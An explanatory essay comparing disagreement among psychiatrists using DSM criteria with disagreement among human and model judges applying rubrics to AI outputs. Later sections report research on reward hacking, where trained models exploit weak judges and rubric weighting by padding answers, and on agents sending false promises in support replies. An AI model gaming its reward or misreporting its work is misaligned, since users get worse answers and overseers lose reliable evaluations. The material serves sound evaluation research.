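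### How a narrower rule can raise agreement and lower validity

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have an illness that a future laboratory test will reveal. Psychiatrists can use one of two rules to diagnose it. Under the first, they diagnose the illness when a patient seems emotionally flat. This is a matter of impression, so the psychiatrists' errors are independent. Under the second, they all read the same records and diagnose the illness only when these show that the patient stayed in a hospital for six months or more.

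| | Seems emotionally flat | Six months in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients diagnosed | 160 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Other patients wrongly diagnosed | 80 of 800 | 16 of 800 |
| Total errors per psychiatrist | 120 | 156 |
| Kappa between two psychiatrists | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Correlation of diagnosis with illness | 0.66 | 0.42 |

A committee that could measure only agreement would choose the second rule, even though it misses 140 of the 200 ill patients. These figures are invented, but the St Louis group faced a similar choice when they left flatness of feeling out of their criteria for schizophrenia. They could measure how well psychiatrists agreed about it, but they had no laboratory test to measure what they lost by leaving it out.

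Committees have argued over the same trade-off in defining depression. DSM-II defines depressive neurosis as an "excessive" reaction to an inner conflict or to an event such as the loss of a loved one or a "cherished possession". In *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology*, Nesse and Stein (2012) ask whether depression after the death of a favourite cat is excessive, and imagine one psychiatrist saying yes and another saying "Obviously not!" DSM-III replaced that judgement with a count of symptoms and a minimum duration of two weeks. Under DSM-IV, a woman who meets the count three weeks after her husband walked out receives the diagnosis, but a widow with the same symptoms three weeks after her husband's death usually doesn't, because grief normally causes such symptoms.

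Some researchers wanted to extend the bereavement exception to other severe losses. Others wanted to abolish it, partly because a longer list of exceptions would reduce reliability. Nesse and Stein accepted that abolishing it would make diagnosis more consistent, but thought it would also make diagnosis less valid and defy common sense, since bereavement is not a mental disorder. DSM-5 abolished the exception in 2013. Those in favor of abolishing it had also argued that depression after a death does not differ clinically from other depression. If they are right, the exception had been excluding people who were ill, and removing it did not simply sacrifice validity for agreement.

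### What the critics say the criteria displaced

Nancy Andreasen, who had worked on DSM-III, later came to think it had done serious damage. Her paper *DSM and the Death of Phenomenology in America* (2006) explains that the manual's developers meant the criteria as "gatekeepers", the minimum needed for a diagnosis, not as full descriptions. But its descriptions had grown from 38 pages in DSM-II to 295, and teachers began to use it as a textbook. Students memorised the lists and stopped reading the older authors who had described patients at length. Taking a patient's history often came to mean going through a checklist.

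A student who knows psychosis only from the criteria might never ask a frightened young man whether familiar streets have begun to look staged for him. If a second student doesn't ask either, a reliability study will count the two as agreeing.

Andreasen gives no measurements of how interviews changed, so the size of the loss is uncertain. She says psychoanalysts had already taught American psychiatrists to discount what patients said about their symptoms, so the criteria can't have displaced careful description everywhere. The introduction to DSM-III also stated that a diagnosis was only a first step and that clinicians would always need more information. But the complaint has lasted, and a 2025 article in Psychiatric Times describes American psychiatry as still ignorant of what its patients experience.

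### Whether the categories have natural boundaries

Kendell and Jablensky argue that a disorder defined by its symptoms is valid only if a "zone of rarity" separates it from neighbouring disorders and from health. Suppose patients were lined up from those with purely schizophrenic symptoms to those with purely depressive ones. If most were near the two ends and few were in the middle, there would be two distinct groups. If they were spread evenly, any boundary would be a choice, and careful wording would only make that choice more precise. A few patients in the middle would not undermine the distinction. Some people have only part of the extra chromosome that defines Down's syndrome, but they are rare enough that nobody doubts the category.

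Most searches for gaps between disorders had failed by 2003. Brockington reports that statistical comparisons repeatedly found no boundary between schizophrenia and the affective psychoses. In one 1991 analysis, bipolar disorder was distinct, but schizophrenia shaded gradually into depression. Kendell and Jablensky know of at least one study that did distinguish schizophrenia from other syndromes, and they stress that researchers had seldom run the right kind of study. They conclude that most diagnoses have not been *shown* to be valid, which means that some still could be.

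On this view, the existence of rival definitions suggests that schizophrenia may have no natural boundary. If it had one, careful people who tried to describe it should have ended up with nearly the same patients, not with 55, 28 and 19 out of 250. A missing boundary would also limit reliability. Kraemer calculates that if psychiatrists can rate severity on a continuous scale with a reliability of 0.70, but must then convert the ratings to a yes or no, kappa cannot exceed 0.49. Some of the disagreement that researchers blame on judges or wording may come from forcing a yes-or-no answer onto patients who differ by degree.

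Kendell and Jablensky set a very high standard for validity. They point out that high blood pressure has no gap separating it from normal blood pressure either, yet doctors rightly treat it. They therefore distinguish validity from *utility*. A diagnosis is useful if it gives a clinician substantial information about the likely course or treatment, and many psychiatric diagnoses do. Spitzer used "validity" for roughly what they call utility, so they could agree with him about all the evidence on schizophrenia and still disagree about whether the diagnosis is valid.

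In practice, people can mistake a convention for a discovery. Suppose a woman asks why she can't sleep or enjoy anything, and her doctor says it's because she has major depression. The diagnosis means having symptoms such as these, so it gives her a name for them and perhaps some information about treatment, but doesn't yet tell her the cause. Kendell and Jablensky think printing a precise definition in an official manual encourages this mistake, even when the manual warns against it.

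The way experts settled the definitions should have discouraged people from treating agreement on a diagnosis as evidence that it was correct. *Robert Spitzer's legacy* (Tyrer, 2018) describes meetings at which Spitzer kept specialists arguing until they agreed on all the essentials, sometimes because they were tired. Tyrer once joked in a lecture that the chairman's casting vote had put borderline personality disorder into DSM-III, and asked whether this was any way to organise a classification. Spitzer growled from the audience, "Don't you believe in democracy?" A vote is a sensible way to choose a common definition when several would do, but it can't establish that the people who fit the definition share an illness.

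### What defenders reply

Nesse and Stein, who also criticize the manual, argue that many of the faults people find in it already existed and that the criteria "revealed" them. Before 1980, a psychiatrist could give an anxious, depressed man who drank too much whichever single diagnosis seemed most important, and no statistic would show that he fitted three. Once surveys applied written criteria to everyone, researchers could see how often disorders overlap. Montero-Espinoza cites estimates that about 45% of people with a diagnosis meet the criteria for more than one, and that 227 different combinations of symptoms qualify as major depression, a count nobody could have made under DSM-II.

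This is a strong reply, and the critics' own evidence supports it. Brockington could compare counts of 55, 28 and 19 patients only because the rules were written down, and he concedes that explicit criteria made disagreement over definitions easier to measure. The 1997 researchers could trace DSM-III-R's success to one requirement because they could delete it and diagnose the patients again. They could not have done that with a New York psychiatrist's private concept of schizophrenia. But DSM-III-R did create some of the faults, since part of the overlap between disorders dates from the exclusions it dropped.

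The reply also holds only if researchers act on the faults they find. Steven Hyman, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, complained in 2010 that the DSM had become an "epistemic prison" because it determined which questions researchers could ask. If journals and funders accept only studies of patients who meet the official criteria, hardly anyone will collect the evidence for better ones. Kendell and Jablensky would keep standard definitions for most clinical trials and surveys but let researchers who study causes choose their patients in other ways, for example by a single symptom or an abnormal test result.

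Studying single symptoms does not entirely avoid the problem. Montero-Espinoza examines anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, which several research programmes treat as a more basic subject than any diagnosis. The psychologists who wrote one well-known pair of anhedonia scales tried to exclude the anhedonia that comes with depression, but other scales do not exclude it. The same person can therefore count as anhedonic on one scale and not on another, even if each scale gives that person the same score every time.

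## Telling an unclear rubric from a mistaken judge in AI evaluation

A program can check an AI system's arithmetic, but it can't check in the same way whether a research report is thorough or a medical answer is safe. For open-ended work like this, evaluators often write a rubric and have a person or a language model apply it. A holistic rubric calls for one overall score, while an analytic rubric has separate criteria, such as "advises the patient to seek emergency care". *Autorubric* (2026) describes software that gives the model judge each criterion separately, so that a good impression on one doesn't influence the next. The software then combines the verdicts. Developers use the scores to compare systems and as rewards in training, so a judge's mistakes can affect what a model learns.

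The five sources of diagnostic disagreement also apply fairly well when two judges disagree about a criterion. The rubric corresponds to the diagnostic manual, and whatever the judge inspects corresponds to the interview.

| Source | Two psychiatrists | Two judges of AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient's condition changes | The output, or a file it depends on, changes |
| Occasion | They see different episodes | They score different attempts at the same task |
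| Information | Only one telephones the patient's sister | Only one sees the log and files as well as the final answer |
| Observation | One misses a pause | One misses a failed step in a long log |
| Criterion | They have different rules for schizophrenia | They fill a gap in the rubric differently |

As in psychiatry, a judge can misapply a clear rule. Criterion variance also takes several forms. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several meanings, from vague ones, which have a clear meaning but an unclear boundary. "Legitimate viewpoint" is ambiguous because political traditions define it differently, whereas "a short answer" is vague.

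### What the judge gets to see

Information variance matters a great deal for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by searching, editing files or running programs. An agent can tell a customer that a refund is on its way whether or not it checked that the customer was entitled to one.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text it received was identical. When given the full record and told to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. It still almost always missed three of the four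 false promises that Mohammadi had added to the reply.

A better judge can't make up for missing evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe an assistant that had three passages to answer from and replied that they did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge who saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. With the passages in view, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. On one benchmark, the worst of three judges with the source material had a balanced accuracy of 0.775, and the best without it had 0.587. (Balanced accuracy averages a judge's success on good and bad outputs, so guessing gives 0.5.)

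Some evidence isn't in the log, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that a judge may need to open the files, query the database or run the code. These checks should make verdicts more accurate, but two judges who choose what to inspect can end up with different information, as two interviewers with the same SCID booklet did.

### Where the comparison fails

Because a finished output does not change between judgments, evaluators can remove subject, occasion and information variance by giving two judges the same saved answer, log and files. Psychiatrists could do this only with recordings or written cases. Some of this variance can return when a judge inspects a live website or database, which someone may have altered since the agent used it.

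A model judge is also cheap to rerun, and unlike a psychiatrist seeing the same patient twice, it doesn't remember its first verdict. Reruns show how often a judge disagrees with itself, and a majority vote can remove some of that noise. If a judge is right 80% of the time on a criterion and its errors vary independently from run to run, a majority of three runs is right about 90% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right about 22% of the time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in one model, GPT-OSS-120B. On the one-fifth of criteria where the model was usually wrong, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine.

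Asking different models has limited value because they may make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings that the models shared.

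Peng and colleagues report that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by 16% for research reports and 21% for programming tasks. They call this surprisingly low, but if overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, judges this accurate would overlap by only about 4% and 7% by chance. On that reading, these judges also shared more mistakes than independent judges would. New York psychiatrists shared habits too, but an evaluator can't get an independent opinion simply by asking a model from another company.

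### A missing citation in the Thai bar examination

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues had three trained examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 essays from a mock bar examination. Every judge received the question, the official marking regulation, a model answer and the essay, and none saw another's score.

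Under the regulation, an essay with the right conclusion gets 0–1 points if its reasoning is unusable, 2–5 if there is some acceptable reasoning, 5–6 if the reasoning is acceptable, 7–8 if it is good and 9–10 if it is very good. One question depended on an exception in company law that protects outsiders who act in good faith. Three essays reached the right conclusion but never cited the section containing the exception. The regulation does not specify how many points an essay should lose for such an omission.

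The examiners gave one of these essays 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it a 1 thought the missing citation made the reasoning unusable. The other two thought the candidate had made the substance of the argument without naming the section. The three models the researchers studied most closely gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5, and all three mentioned the missing citation in their explanations.

More careful reading would not have helped, because the examiners had all seen the omission. Nor was the first examiner generally harsh. The examiners' average scores were 5.5, 6.3 and 6.1 on the other 12 essays, but 1.3, 6.7 and 7.2 on the three with the omission. Agreement among the examiners (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.36 on all 15 essays and 0.73 without those three. The sample is tiny, and the 95% interval for the 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71, but the examiners' comments support the same conclusion. They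 wrote these comments separately, whereas Ward's pairs of psychiatrists had to agree on a reason for their disagreement.

A new rule would have to be worded carefully, though. If it set a fixed penalty for not citing the section, the examiners could hardly disagree about whether it applied. But if the penalty were for not *making the argument*, they would still have to interpret the essay to decide whether the candidate's remarks on good faith amounted to the exception.

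Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 on the three essays, and none consistently scored them as low as the first examiner. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the models converged on the majority's reading, which is a little too strong, since several used the "acceptable" band, which no examiner had used for the essay scored 1, 7 and 8. But the warning that follows from their conclusion is sound. A developer who picks the model that agrees best with the examiners' average will discard any model that scores as the minority does, even though the regulation also permits the minority's reading.

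One model, GPT-5.4 Mini, made a mistake that gaps in the regulation can't explain. It wrote that the reasoning in these essays was wrong or incomplete, then gave them 7.5 or 8, which are scores for good reasoning.

### A rubric without weights

Judges can agree on every criterion and still disagree about which answer is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A describes walking and taking the bus, and mentions that walking is free. Answer B recommends one option in at most 12 words.

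| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions cost | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Score for A** | | | **0.70** | **0.30** |
| **Score for B** | | | **0.30** | **0.70** |

With the first weighting, A gets 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and B gets 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. With the second, the scores are reversed, and with equal weights the answers tie at 0.50. If the rubric contains only the four criteria, a judge who chooses A and a judge who chooses B have both followed it. Psychiatrists using DSM-I were in the same position when a patient had both hallucinations and a low mood.

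Pan and colleagues tested whether models detect when a rubric doesn't determine a winner. They generated pairs of short answers that a program could score exactly on five criteria, and showed each pair in both orders. In 400 of these presentations, each answer was better than the other on at least one criterion. When the instructions didn't cover trade-offs, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner in 176 of the 400. In 119 of those, its reply didn't state the trade-off it had made, so a reader would not have known that the verdict depended on one. When the instructions included an explicit rule that an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, the model chose a winner in none of the 400. The reply format also changed, but the rule probably explains most of the drop from 44% to zero.

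When a judge breaks a clearly stated rule, the mistake is the judge's and not the rubric's. Pan and colleagues found such mistakes when they gave six smaller models the correct result for every criterion, told them to withhold a verdict when the criteria conflicted, and forbade them to count which answer had won more criteria. With their reasoning modes off or absent, the models judged every pair without a conflict correctly, but chose a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 pairs with a conflict. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer after the two swapped places, that answer had won more criteria. Models with reasoning turned on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments.

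Even a judge who follows the rule perfectly can disagree with another person about how well an answer meets the criteria. In a separate data set, people rated pairs of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also chose the better answer overall. When Pan and colleagues applied the explicit rule to each person's own ratings, the result contradicted that person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 cases. When they used the average ratings of three other people instead, it contradicted the choice in 28.8%. The rule and the answers were the same both times, so the additional disagreement came from how people rated the answers. Some may have missed a false statement, and others may have had a different idea of "helpful", but the ratings alone don't show which.

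### Judges who miss requirements or add their own

Researchers can count a judge's mistakes only if the criteria have right answers. Peng and colleagues started with rubrics for research reports and programming agents and removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check. One of these required the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date. Two groups of people then independently decided whether the output met the criterion in each of 2,458 output-criterion pairs. They agreed on 90.4% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

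The best of 18 models had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on programming logs. The two human groups averaged 94.5% and 90.5%, but this comparison favours the humans because their own verdicts helped determine the right answers.

Peng and colleagues found that judges erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion or by adding requirements of their own. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro approved a reply in English because the user had written in English, although the rubric required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a report that described the right software filters because the report did not explicitly call them a necessary precaution.

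Other cases are less clear. One criterion required an agent to read a file before editing it. The agent edited a file it had just created without reading it first, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted this. Peng and colleagues count Gemini's judgment as an error, but a programmer might reasonably think the agent already knew what was in the file. So some of the criteria that survived the filter could probably still be interpreted in two ways.

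An experiment that changed the judges' workload but not the wording of the criteria gives stronger evidence of judges' mistakes. Every model tested was less accurate when it checked four or five criteria at once against a programming log than when it checked one at a time, often by more than ten percentage points. The logs averaged about 49,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so there were many details to miss.

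Judges sometimes give scores that the rubric doesn't allow. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) describes six models that applied a yes-or-no rubric to citations. In 29% of the 378 cases on which they disagreed, at least one model gave half a mark.

### Physicians with the same written criteria

For HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of medical conversations, physicians judged a set of responses against written criteria. Its developers reported agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, and the same range between physicians and a model judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts on 29,511 cases, most of which had two physicians each. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they considered the criterion met 77% of the time, they would often have agreed by chance, so kappa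 is only about 0.36, which is in the range labelled "questionable" in the official report on the DSM-5 trials.

Few physicians were consistently lenient or harsh, and such differences accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of it to the particular case. That share includes real differences between good and bad responses, on which physicians often agreed, so it isn't a measure of disagreement.

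Gaps in the conversation made a clearer difference. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the user's question was ambiguous or left out something important, compared with 13.2% when it had no such gap and the medicine was settled, and 13.4% when only the medical knowledge was uncertain. They probably filled the gaps with different assumptions. If a user mentions chest pain but not her age, one physician may picture a student and another a pensioner, and they will disagree about whether the response was urgent enough. This isn't information variance in the usual sense, because all the physicians read the same text. A better-specified case would help, and a criterion that stated what to assume might too.

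These gaps still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining variation came from individual physicians judging inconsistently.

### One task and two judges

Suppose an office asks an AI agent to move Friday's meeting to an earlier time when all six members are free, book a room and tell everyone. At 5 p.m. on Wednesday, the agent emails the members that the meeting is now at 8 a.m. on Thursday. The rubric has four criteria and an overall verdict of pass or fail. Judge 1 and Judge 2 both see the email and the room booking, but only Judge 2 has the agent's log.

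| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Why they differ | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it check all six calendars? | No | Yes | Only the log shows the six checks | Information variance |
| Does the room seat six? | No | Yes | The booking lists five seats, and Judge 2 missed this | Observation variance |
| Did it email every member? | No | Yes | Judge 1 also wanted the email to ask for a reply | Clear rule misapplied |
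| Did it give reasonable notice? | No | Yes | Both counted 15 hours | Criterion variance |
| Does it pass overall? | Fail | Pass | Each added up its own verdicts | All of the above |

An evaluator who sees only "fail" and "pass" can't tell whether the rubric is unclear or a judge is mistaken. The evaluator can first give Judge 1 the log, which settles the question about calendars. Next, the evaluator can ask both judges to quote the parts of the record and rubric that support their verdicts. Judge 2 then finds the five seats, and Judge 1 finds no requirement to ask for a reply. Quotations are safer than explanations because, as Mohammadi notes, a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

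Both judges now agree about the calendars, the room and the email, but not about the notice. They quote the same two times, and they can't determine from the record whether 15 hours is reasonable. They may still disagree about the overall verdict too, because Judge 2 passes the agent for meeting three of the four criteria, while Judge 1 fails it because one person will have to stand. The rubric's author could add a minimum notice period and a rule for combining the criteria, and experiments such as *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) test the effects of such edits. But someone at the office first has to decide how much notice people need and whether a missing chair matters.

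## What rewriting a rubric changes, and what it does not

If the office decides that people need a day's notice of a moved meeting, the rubric's author can add that to the rubric. But asking the office takes time, and a large evaluation may have dozens of vague criteria. One shortcut is to have another model rewrite the criteria that model judges disagree about. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested this in October 2026.

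### Editing the criteria that judges disagree about

The experiment used news summaries, medical conversations from HealthBench and short dialogues, all of which people had already scored. Five judges (three Claude models and one small model each from OpenAI and Google) judged a sample of outputs on each criterion and explained each verdict in a sentence or two. A criterion was more contested when more of the ten possible pairs of judges disagreed on it. An editor model then rewrote the most contested criteria, up to half of the criteria for any one quality, such as coherence. It received the outputs the judges had disagreed on and the judges' explanations, but no human scores. Where the judges had all passed one output and all failed another, the new criterion came with those two outputs as examples.

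Almost any rewriting with examples might help judges agree, even if the old wording was fine. As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of criteria that were not among the most contested, 23 in each version.

| Material and measure | Original rubric | Contested criteria rewritten | Other criteria rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries: judges with each other | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
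| News summaries: judges with experts | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| Medical: judges with each other | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| Medical: judges with physicians | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Dialogues: judges with each other | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| Dialogues: judges with people | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges throughout. The measure of agreement with people differs for each kind of material, so those rows can't be compared with one another.

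For the news summaries, rewriting the contested criteria raised alpha by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092), and rewriting the others did not raise it. So the contested criteria did contain wording that the judges read differently. But the judges' agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), so any gain was probably small. For the other two kinds of material, neither form of agreement changed enough to meet the standard set in advance. The medical test was weak because the editor changed only 5 of 34 criteria, and these applied to 15% of the items.

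Judges can come to agree with each other without moving closer to the experts. Suppose a rubric requires a summary to include "the important information". Two of four judges take this to mean the main event, and the other two also want the background. The two readings lead to different verdicts on 20 of 100 summaries. The experts meant only the main event. If the judges make no other mistakes, two judges picked at random agree on about 87% of summaries, and the average judge agrees with the experts on 90%.

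An editor who doesn't know what the experts meant now picks one reading and states it clearly, so all four judges agree on every summary. The judges match the experts on all 100 summaries if the editor picked the main event, and on 80 if not. If both choices are equally likely, the expected match is 90%, the same as before. Similarly, psychiatry's rival criteria for schizophrenia were about equally reliable but picked out very different numbers of patients.

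A real editor doesn't choose wording at random, but its choice may favour the judges over the experts. The editor here was a Claude model, as were three of the five judges, so it may have chosen wording that Claude models happen to interpret the same way.

### Conventions that the rubric leaves out

Judges can also read a criterion the same way from the start and still differ from human raters. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared human raters with three language models and Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted score and writes no text. On all seven sets of material with graded scores, the four models agreed with one another more than with the human raters.

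One set was essays by school students learning English, which trained raters had scored from 1 to 5 on six traits. For cohesion, the judges matched the human score on 36% to 45% of essays, not far from the 45% agreement between the two human raters. For grammar, the judges matched the human score on 0.4% to 19% of essays, although the two raters agreed on 50%.

The cohesion levels are based on features a reader can point to, such as transitional words. The grammar levels run from errors "throughout" through "many", "some" and "minimal" to "few or no", but the rubric doesn't define how many errors count as "many". The trained raters had probably learned this from other students' essays. The judges had only the rubric's text, which also describes the top level as "native-like facility", and they scored nearly everyone too low.

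Of Jev's errors on the six traits, 99.5% were too low, the same lopsided pattern that two psychiatrists produce when one follows a stricter rule. When Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to every score, exact matches rose from 13–30%, depending on the judge, to 47–60%. The human raters matched each other on 51%. The judges evidently detected much of what the raters did but scored it lower.

Other criteria show the same contrast. When scoring a chatbot's replies, all the judges came closest to the human scores on verbosity, because the amount of detail in a reply is easy to see. But on whether a chatbot "discusses topics in depth", each judge matched the raters on only one of 25 dialogues. The raters may have judged depth by the standards of a chatbot.

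However, judges should not learn every convention that raters have. One answer falsely stated that an SD card, the memory card in a camera, doesn't need a power supply. Two of three raters called the answer entirely accurate and the third called it mostly accurate, while the judges scored the answer lower for the error. In another set, the criterion was whether a reply used a given fact well. For 18 replies, the data contained a placeholder instead of a fact, but the raters marked the criterion as met every time. Training a judge to match these scores would teach it to overlook errors.

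Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the conventions afterwards from the judges' errors, and they did not test judges that had been given those conventions. There was also an exception among the models. Perplexity's Decider matched the human essay scores 51% of the time with the same wording and no examples, and nothing in its published training data explains why.

### Judges who barely respond to the criterion

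Rewriting a criterion can help only if the judge's verdict depends on it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict the HealthBench verdicts of a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the answer. The classifier did far better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers.

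Some of this predictability would remain even if the judge were perfect. Few answers name the correct starting dose of a drug, and most contain some general advice, so one could predict many of the judge's verdicts just from how demanding each criterion is.

In a second, more worrying experiment, Bagaria and colleagues had another model write pairs of answers, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge told them apart correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs, got them the wrong way round in 17.8%, and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. When the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both a criterion that requires the right dose and its reverse, which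 requires a wrong one. Even so, rewording the criteria is unlikely to fix a judge this unresponsive. The best judges in Peng's study did far better, so the result is mainly a warning about cheap judges. An evaluator can test these on pairs of answers with obvious verdicts.

Better judges still make mistakes, but odder ones. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does *not* ask the user for more information. During preliminary checks for *Agreement Without Alignment*, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a response made up entirely of questions, correctly explained that it failed, and then marked the criterion as met. The mistake was the judge's, because the criterion states which output to give for a failure. But a clear criterion is sometimes worth rewriting if judges often misapply it. Here, the simplest fix may be to reword it as "asks the user for more information" and have a program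 reverse the verdict.

### Whether a criterion should have only one reading

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* argues that rewording a rubric until good judges all agree can be worse than leaving them in disagreement. It discusses an experiment in which a panel of models applied principles from Anthropic's constitution for its models and disagreed about what counted as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios. The researchers who ran the experiment proposed making such rules more precise, or restricting how models interpret them, to make verdicts consistent.

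The objection is that reasonable people also disagree about what benefits humanity, so the models' disagreement reveals a choice about values that somebody has to make. If the models had agreed, the choice would still have existed, but people would have been more likely to mistake one answer for the only correct one.

This argument is strong for words like "harmful" or "legitimate" and weaker for "a short answer", where any sensible limit will usually do. The paper accepts that a model often has to settle on one meaning to be useful, but objects that nobody can see who chose the meaning or challenge the choice. DSM-III's committees settled definitions by argument and exhaustion, but psychiatrists at least knew who had taken part. When an editor model replaces "important information" with "the main event", the change looks like a clarification, and people may not notice that the model has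 chosen a meaning.

### When a model learns to satisfy the rubric

Patients may learn which complaints lead to which diagnosis, but nobody trains them repeatedly to meet DSM criteria the way developers train models to score well on a rubric. In reinforcement learning with a rubric, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, the model will tend to produce more of it. A flaw that would cause a few wrong verdicts in an ordinary evaluation can therefore change how the model writes.

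*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. One judge supplied the rewards, and three stronger models from different companies used the same rubrics to check its verdicts.

With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising while the stronger models' scores levelled off. Early in the medical training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted one as enough. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not grow.

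Even with better judges, the rubric often favored answers that the same judges liked less without it. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

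The rubrics' weighting may explain this result. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. Rubric authors can list ten facts that a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead. A model therefore gains points by adding relevant-sounding material, but each extra statement is another chance to be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and they ran each training setup only once. The judges without a rubric might also prefer shorter answers, although that wouldn't explain the lower marks for factual correctness.

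*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides a check that relies less on models' preferences, because physicians wrote the criteria and the developers kept them out of training, though a model still applied them. After another small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on medical rubrics, its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed kind of rubric but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the physicians' criteria. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was to avoid burying the advice to see a doctor in a long text.

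The researchers attribute the loss to how the points are added up. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and one of them is telling the parent to seek urgent care. An answer that meets this criterion and four others scores 0.5, while an answer that omits the urgent advice but meets seven others scores 0.7. The researchers grouped the criteria and gave points for a group only if an answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss without any change to the wording, whereas cutting the length of answers by 42% recovered almost none.

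The full method also gave each group a "failure clause", which cancels all of the group's points for a failure such as delaying urgent care. The mood exclusion in the Research Diagnostic Criteria for schizophrenia works in much the same way. With failure clauses, the model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, which is better than 26.0 but still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

### Choosing a remedy

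The right response to a disagreement depends on what the evaluator finds on looking into it.

| Finding | First thing to try |
|---|---|
| The judges saw different logs or files | Give them all the same evidence |
| A judge accepts half of a two-part criterion | Split the criterion, or use a better judge |
| The judges cite the same evidence but fill a gap differently | Ask the person responsible for the task, then rewrite |
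| The judges agree with one another but score lower than trained raters | Add examples that the raters have scored |
| Scores rise in training, but judges without the rubric prefer the old answers | Change the weights, add penalties or stop training |

Starting with the evidence makes sense because a log is easy to supply, and neither a better judge nor a clearer rubric can make up for a missing one.

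Disagreement between judges will not reveal every problem. The judges of the students' grammar mostly erred in the same direction, so an evaluator who looked only for criteria they disagreed on could easily have missed the one they judged least accurately. An evaluator also needs some outputs that competent people have scored, including ones on which all the judges agree.

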